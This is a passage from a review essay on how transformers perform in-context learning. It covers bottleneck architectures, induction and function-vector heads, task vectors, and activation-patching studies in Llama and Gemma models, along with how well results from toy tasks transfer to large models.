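In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) changed the architecture to test whether a network that represents the hidden variable generalises better than one that compares the query with earlier examples. In a standard transformer, the query can attend to every example. In their alternative, one transformer compresses the examples into a short vector, called the bottleneck, and a second network receives only this vector and the query. The second network can't look up similar examples, so the bottleneck has to summarise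 the task.

They gave the two designs equal numbers of weights and compared them on several kinds of regression and classification, picture puzzles from intelligence tests, the potion task Alchemy, and real data about cells in which biologists had switched off genes. In the gene task, the hidden variable is the set of genes switched off. Each network predicted the answer to a single query after a fixed set of examples.

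"Unseen" meant different things in different tasks. In regression and classification, the hidden variables came from the training distribution, but the queries were spread three times as widely as in training. In the other three tasks, the hidden variables were new combinations of parts seen in training, much like the unseen pairs of coefficients modulo 29.

The bottleneck had no significant benefit. In regression, both designs did much worse on distant queries, though the standard transformer's performance dropped slightly less. In classification and the combination tasks, both generalised fairly well.

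Mittal and colleagues then looked for the cause. Either the bottleneck did not contain the hidden variable, or the second network did not use it properly.

1. They trained a linear probe on the bottleneck. In most tasks, it recovered the hidden variable accurately, and much better than a probe on the raw examples did. The main exceptions were complicated nonlinear regression and some classification tasks, where the examples left the hidden variable uncertain.
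2. They added a training signal that rewarded the network for making the hidden variable easy to read. This improved performance only slightly, and only on the picture puzzles.
3. They replaced the second network with the true formula. In linear regression, for example, they converted the bottleneck into a weight vector and took its dot product with the query. Generalisation improved greatly, and most of the tasks they tried this on were effectively solved.

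They conclude that the networks had found the right hidden variable but had not learned to use it correctly. As a hypothetical example, suppose the rule is y = w·x with a single input, and almost all training queries lie between −2 and 2. The second network only needs to multiply correctly in that range. If its output levels off further out, it may answer 6 instead of 10 for x = 5 and w = 2, even though the bottleneck contains the exact value of w.

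The exception was that the true formula performed poorly on regression when the hidden variable was all the weights of a small neural network. Mittal and colleagues suspect that so many weights are too hard to infer from the examples, while a method that compares inputs directly doesn't need to infer them.

The diagnosis is convincing for linear regression but less certain in general. The regression tests changed the range of the queries but kept the same type of hidden variable, so they mainly measured how well a learned function extends beyond its training range. Arithmetic modulo 29 doesn't test this, because all 29 numbers occur in training. In the combination tasks, which are more like modular arithmetic, the standard transformer already did well, leaving little room for improvement. Mittal and colleagues also describe the problem as a limitation of transformers, but replacing the second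 transformer with an MLP didn't help either.

The bottleneck did make the networks easier to interpret. The researchers found directions in its activations that they could change to make the predictions match a different hidden variable, but they found no such directions in the standard transformer. Steering did work in ordinary transformers for Markov chains, but those results concerned three stored tasks, whereas linear regression with a new vector for every sequence has no stored task to retrieve. For unseen chains, Yan and colleagues erased information but did not write in a new chain. The closest thing to a successful replacement in an unseen task is the experiment on number generators, in which changing one attention head's output made the network predict as if the modulus were different.

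### When many tasks are still possible

Separating inference from prediction may help more when the prompt leaves the task uncertain. *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2025) studied this with about 12,000 hidden Markov models built from shared parts. The hidden variable is the list of choices made for each part, and the Bayesian predictor can be computed exactly.

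Transformers of four sizes matched this predictor at the start of a sequence, diverged from it after a few tokens, and gradually came back as the prompt ruled out more models. Larger networks deviated less, but neither size nor training on more short sequences eliminated the deviation. The close match between weights and Bayesian probabilities in the three-task networks may therefore depend on the small number of candidate tasks.

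Gagnon and colleagues tried to reduce the bump by splitting the work. A separate network reads the prompt and draws S guesses z₁ to z_S about the task. The transformer predicts the next token once for each guess, and the final prediction is the average:

P(next token | prompt) ≈ (1/S) · Σ P(next token | prompt, zᵢ).

During training, the researchers ran the original transformer on a separate sequence of 100 tokens from the same source and averaged its activations. The transformer learned to use this average as a description of the task, and the other network learned to guess the average from much shorter prompts. It does not guess the value of the true hidden variable, which would be unavailable outside an artificial task.

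With five guesses, the split version of the smallest transformer, which has 1.1 million weights, came about as close to the Bayesian predictions as an ordinary transformer with 6.3 million, and more guesses brought it closer. These weight counts exclude the guessing network, which the researchers deliberately made larger than necessary. The split version of the largest transformer did worse than the original however many guesses it drew. Gagnon and colleagues suggest that a larger transformer already handles uncertain prompts better and so gains less from the split, but they also consider engineering problems a possible cause.

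## What toy tasks show that natural language cannot, and what carries over

In the toy setups, researchers chose every training task, so they knew which test tasks were unseen. Nobody knows this for a language model trained on web text, because the text is too large for anyone to read and even an odd task may resemble something in it. Researchers therefore can't tell from a correct answer on a new prompt whether the model retrieved the task or inferred it.

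### Random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) shows how hard it is to separate retrieval from inference in language models. Min and colleagues gave models a few labelled examples but replaced the labels with random ones, so that a prompt might label an enthusiastic film review "negative". Accuracy dropped only slightly on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The set of possible labels, the kind of text in the examples and the format mattered more than whether the labels were correct. If the model had no other way of knowing the possible labels, even random English words as labels worked much better than no labels.

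This looks like task retrieval. The web contains many film reviews with ratings, so a prompt with reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" may be enough to identify the task, even if the labels are wrong.

But the result also fits task inference. Suppose a predictor assigns probability to two rules, the ordinary labelling and its reverse, and allows for some mistakes under either. About half of random labels agree with each rule, so the evidence roughly cancels out and the predictor keeps its prior preference for the ordinary rule. It would behave like the models in the experiment, even though it could learn the reversed rule from consistent examples. Reversing every label would be a better test, because all the examples would support the same unusual rule.

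Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* that the query alone can reveal the task. In a task that pairs celebrities with their careers, "singer" is a reasonable answer to "Taylor Swift" even without any examples.

The answers in a prompt's examples matter more when the inputs reveal less about the task. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) shuffle the answers in a range of short language tasks to make the examples uninformative, then measure what restores the right answer. In the equation modulo 29, only the answers depend on the coefficients, so if all the answers in a prompt were random, accuracy would fall to about 3.4%, the rate of random guessing, whatever the network had learned in training.

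### What else the artificial setting makes possible

The experimenter can calculate the best possible prediction for a toy task, but usually not for natural text. Yan and colleagues faced this problem when they looked for their task vectors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Each prompt listed up to 128 statements by one of three personas, and they wrote the model's activations as a weighted mix of three persona vectors. Each persona had a weight of one third when the prompt had no statements, and the correct persona's weight rose to 0.95 with 128 statements.

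Yan and colleagues can say that the weights move in the right direction but not whether they match the Bayesian probabilities, because nobody knows how much more likely each statement is to come from the right persona than from either of the others. If it were twice as likely, the Bayesian predictor would give the right persona a probability of 0.94 after five statements. If it were only 3% more likely, the predictor would need about 117 statements to reach the same probability.

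Toy tasks also allow exhaustive testing. Testing all 841 inputs modulo 29 revealed which queries a network could answer by rescaling an earlier example, and a sample of a few dozen would have shown this pattern less clearly. Nobody can list every possible input to a translation task. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by giving a language model a task with 100 inputs and 30 rules, only 3,000 combinations in all.

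Finally, researchers can retrain a small network with one factor changed, such as the number of tasks or the speed at which an induction head forms. Retraining a language model takes much more compute, but it is possible at moderate sizes. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) compares models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters under four training curricula with equal compute. It measures how much each model depends on its most induction-like heads by switching them off, with random heads as a control.

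### Induction heads or function vectors?

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* drew much of its causal evidence from small attention-only models and proposed that induction heads drive in-context learning in large ones too. Yin and Steinhardt tested this proposal in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

The researchers compared induction heads with function-vector heads. A function vector is a task vector built from the outputs of selected attention heads, averaged over many prompts for one task. Adding it to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without useful examples. To select these heads, the researchers inserted each head's average output separately into prompts with shuffled answers and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

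In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. However, function-vector heads usually scored higher on induction than 90% of all heads, and induction heads usually ranked as high on the function-vector score. Removing many induction heads therefore also removes some function-vector heads. To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, then removed function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads.

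In models with more than a billion parameters, removing only induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced it greatly, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of heads were about equally important, so studying only that model would have led to the wrong conclusion about the larger ones.

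Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure even more important than model size. They counted correct answers after ten examples, while *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measured how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference in loss can grow when a model gets worse. If some damage raises the loss by 0.3 at the 50th token and by 0.1 at the 500th, the model appears to have gained 0.2 in in-context learning. The earlier paper reports that removing most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning, and it offers a similar explanation. By its measure, induction heads did matter more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models got larger.

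The comparison slightly favours function vector heads. The researchers chose them by their effect on language tasks and then tested them on other language tasks, but chose induction heads by their attention to repeated random tokens. Copying also can't answer most questions about antonyms or capitals, because the answer isn't in the prompt. Models of similar size did need their induction heads on the synthetic sequences in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*.

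The Markov chain networks suggest a way to reconcile these results. They used a statistical induction head to estimate unseen chains and an averaged task vector to retrieve stored ones. If antonyms and capitals are stored tasks for a language model, it probably uses something like a function vector for them. This is only an interpretation, since nobody can check which tasks count as stored.

The order of learning also has a parallel in small networks. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps heads develop function vectors, but they also consider that these heads may simply take on several functions at once. They propose testing this by removing induction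 heads during training to see whether function vectors still develop.

### A hidden country between question and answer

In the task with nested powers, probes could read an intermediate value from the network, but nobody replaced that value to see whether the answer changed. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (Hong et al., 2025) reports a similar experiment on Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters.

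A typical prompt is "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," and the answer is Ottawa. The country that links each city to its capital never appears. The puzzles cover more than 40 countries, with cities, universities or landmarks as inputs and capitals or telephone codes as outputs. With 20 examples in the prompt, the model was highly accurate.

To test whether the model identifies the country first, the researchers patched activations between two different kinds of puzzle.

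1. They ran the model on a prompt that pairs universities with telephone codes. If the last university is EPFL in Switzerland, for example, the answer is 41.
2. They ran it on a prompt that pairs cities with capitals. If the last city is Birmingham, the answer is London.
3. They copied the output of two neighbouring attention heads in layer 24 from the first run into the second.

The patch should push the model towards 41 if these heads carry a finished answer, and towards Bern, which appears in neither answer, if they carry the country. In experiments like this, the capital of the inserted country entered the model's top ten answers at least 73% of the time and came first more than 40% of the time. Without the patch, that capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

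The patch had little effect when the prompt contained two examples instead of 20. A smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, had a much weaker and noisier version of the mechanism and was much less accurate.

This is strong causal evidence that a large model can compute and use an intermediate concept it has never been shown. But the country is unlike the hidden variable in a toy task because it changes from one example to the next within a prompt, while the rule, such as "give the capital", stays the same. Hong and colleagues found other heads, mostly in deeper layers, whose outputs depend on whether the prompt asks for capitals or telephone codes. The evidence that those heads represent the rule is less complete.

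### Adding a hidden number

Hu and colleagues studied a hidden variable that stays fixed throughout the prompt. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct five examples of the form x → x + k, with inputs from 1 to 100 and k from 1 to 30, and then a new input.

They searched for a small set of attention heads whose average outputs, added to a prompt with no examples, would make the model add k. The search selected 33 of the 1,024 heads. Most of these seemed to convey only general information, such as that the answer should be a number. Replacing a head's output with its average over all values of k showed that just three heads carried most of the information about k.

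| Prompt and intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five examples, no intervention | 0.87 |
| No examples, vector from all 33 heads added | 0.85 |
| No examples, only three of the 33 heads carry information about k | 0.79 |
| No examples, vector from 33 heads chosen by an older method | 0.31 |
| Five examples, the three heads replaced by their averages | 0.43 |

Replacing three other heads from the 33 had almost no effect. The method also worked for five values of k left out of the search, so it generalized beyond the 25 used in the search. Still, the model kept about half its accuracy without the three heads, so other parts must also carry information about k.

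Each of the three heads stores k in six dimensions. Four of these dimensions vary periodically as k increases, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and together they identify the last digit. For example, if k is odd and leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5, it must end in 7. The other two dimensions change slowly with k and distinguish 7 from 17 and 27. This resembles how the networks trained on number generators combined several remainders.

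Hong and colleagues trained a two-layer network from scratch on the same task and found a different layout. Whether k took 4, 8 or 16 values, the network's task vectors lay almost exactly on a straight line, which accounted for more than 99.9% of their variation. Mixing the vectors for the smallest and largest k made the network add a number between those two. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, they conclude that both small and large models separate hidden concepts, but their evidence for hidden numbers comes only from small networks.

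In both studies, a few dimensions are enough to represent k, but those dimensions are arranged differently, so the small network's geometry would have been a poor predictor of Llama's. One likely reason is that the small network had only one task to learn and at most 16 values to distinguish, while Llama must handle numbers in many other contexts.

Circular representations also carry over, with a similar complication. According to Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, Llama 3.1 8B represents numbers on circles in its activations, much like the networks that add modulo 113. But to find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14 and converts the result to February, rather than going halfway round a circle of 12 months as one would expect. Goodfire, an interpretability company, sees this as an efficient reuse of ordinary addition. A network trained only on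 months would not have learned ordinary addition, so it could not reuse it.

These experiments use familiar arithmetic, so they can't distinguish retrieving a known rule from inferring a new one. A less familiar rule is "off-by-one addition", where 1 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 5 and so 3 + 3 = 7. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) traces it in several models and finds the same three kinds of attention head in each. Previous-token heads attend to the preceding token, "function induction" heads pass on the change to the answer instead of copying a token, and consolidation heads act near the output. These roles carry over between models more reliably than the number of heads, since Llama-3 8B has three function induction heads and Mistral 7B has seven.

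### A map made of ordinary words

Researchers can be more confident that a model hasn't seen a task if the task depends on an arbitrary assignment. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Park and colleagues placed 16 common words on a 4 × 4 grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk over it, in which consecutive words are always neighbours (e.g. "apple bird milk sand"). There are about 21 trillion ways to arrange 16 words on the grid, so the model has almost certainly never seen a given arrangement.

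As the walk grew longer, the model began to predict valid next words. When the researchers averaged its activations for each word and plotted the two main components, the words formed the grid. The post *in context learning of representations can be explained by…* reproduces the main results on the same model. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, jackransome recovers other graph shapes the same way.

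The model might be able to predict the next word without this map. An induction head can copy a word that followed the current one earlier in the walk, and every such word is a neighbour of the current word. The first step of an induction circuit could also produce the map as a by-product. That step adds information about the previous word to each position, so a word's average activation includes information about all its neighbours. Words with common neighbours then have similar averages, and the first two principal components of these averages tend to show the grid.

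Two tests could show whether the model uses the map. The first moves a word's activation to another place on the map and checks whether the predictions change accordingly. The second checks whether the model ever predicts a step between neighbours that have not yet appeared next to each other in the prompt, since copying could not produce that prediction.

### Task vectors in pretrained models

Yan and colleagues looked for their two subspaces in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They treated 12 simple word tasks, such as English to French, as seen. They created tasks that were probably unseen by applying an unnatural change to the input word or the answer.

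With more examples, the activations for ordinary tasks moved towards the matching task vector, as in the small networks. The activations for the altered tasks stayed almost perpendicular to the plane of the ordinary ones. The pattern was clearest in the middle layers and appeared in every model except Gemma-3-4B.

The perpendicular directions are even weaker evidence in pretrained models than in the small networks, because the overlap expected by chance shrinks as the residual stream gets wider, and Llama-3-8B's has 4,096 dimensions instead of 128. Yan and colleagues also have no equivalent of the double dissociation for pretrained models. They call their evidence from these models observational and leave such interventions to future work.

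Two studies from 2026 intervene on related structures, though they don't test the split between seen and unseen tasks. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* uses prompts in which every example has the same factual relation. In Llama-3-8B, patching a subspace of about 70 dimensions restored 79% of the accuracy lost from corrupting the prompt, while patching all the remaining dimensions restored none of it. Inserting the component for a different relation also redirected the model's answers towards that relation. These swaps are more informative than the restored accuracy because, in some experiments, the researchers found the subspace by relating activations to the correct answers, so it may contain information about the answers as well as the rule.

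*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends such work to Llama-3.1 70B, the largest model in any of these studies. It uses tasks such as antonyms and capitals, with 24 examples in the prompt. It patches activations after corrupting the descriptions, the labels or the query. The subspaces became more stable with more examples in the smaller Llama models it also examined.

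The Markov chain networks that retrieved stored chains gave every position about equal weight when they averaged their codes. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* finds that a language model's task signal is also approximately a sum of contributions from the examples, but that clear examples count for more than ambiguous ones. In another departure from simple averaging, Hu and colleagues report that when one example contributes an error to the estimate of k, later examples often push the estimate in the opposite direction.

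### Objections to transfer

He et al. warn that it is not yet known which of their lessons apply to realistic language models and which are specific to modular arithmetic.

Toy vocabularies are tiny. The network modulo 29 has 29 symbols, while language models have tens of thousands or more. Restricting the prompts given to a language model, as Hu and colleagues did, makes the task comparable but doesn't undo what the model learned from its full vocabulary. The experiments with ABA and ABB patterns showed that vocabulary size can also affect the mechanism.

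Most toy sequences also have a single hidden variable that never changes, whereas a web page has a topic, a language, an author and a style, any of which may change partway through. Tasks with hidden states or several groups per sequence capture some of this variation, as do Hong and colleagues' puzzles, which combine a fixed rule with a country that changes. Far more things vary at once in ordinary text than in any of these tasks.

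The objection about curated training data applies most strongly to modular arithmetic, because He and colleagues had to balance their batches in a way that nobody balances web text. But the need for curation seems specific to the modular task rather than general to in-context learning. Networks learned regression, Markov chains and group multiplication from randomly drawn sequences, and an uneven mixture of classes even helped Chan and colleagues' networks.

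The objection that solutions change with the network is harder to answer. Two-layer and four-layer networks solved the same modular equation differently, and the way researchers split numbers into tokens affected how well networks predicted number generators. The two-layer network and Llama also differed on adding k, and Gemma-2-2B differed from Gemma-2-27B. Yin and Steinhardt take their results as evidence against strong versions of the idea that different models learn the same mechanisms.

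Even if the exact circuit differs, a more general description may still hold, for example that a few heads collect information about the rule and later parts of the network apply it. The experiments on pretrained models support this kind of description fairly well. They provide much less evidence that thresholds carry over, such as the number of training tasks at which a network switches from retrieval to inference. Testing that would require control over the tasks used to train a large model.

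Researchers could also give toy tasks to pretrained models. If the letters are assigned at random, the multiplication table of an eight-element group is very unlikely to be in any model's training data. The training data would cover groups in general, but the model would have to infer each letter's meaning from the prompt. The targeted tests for copying, identity and cancellation would then work as they do in the small networks, and each has a known right answer.
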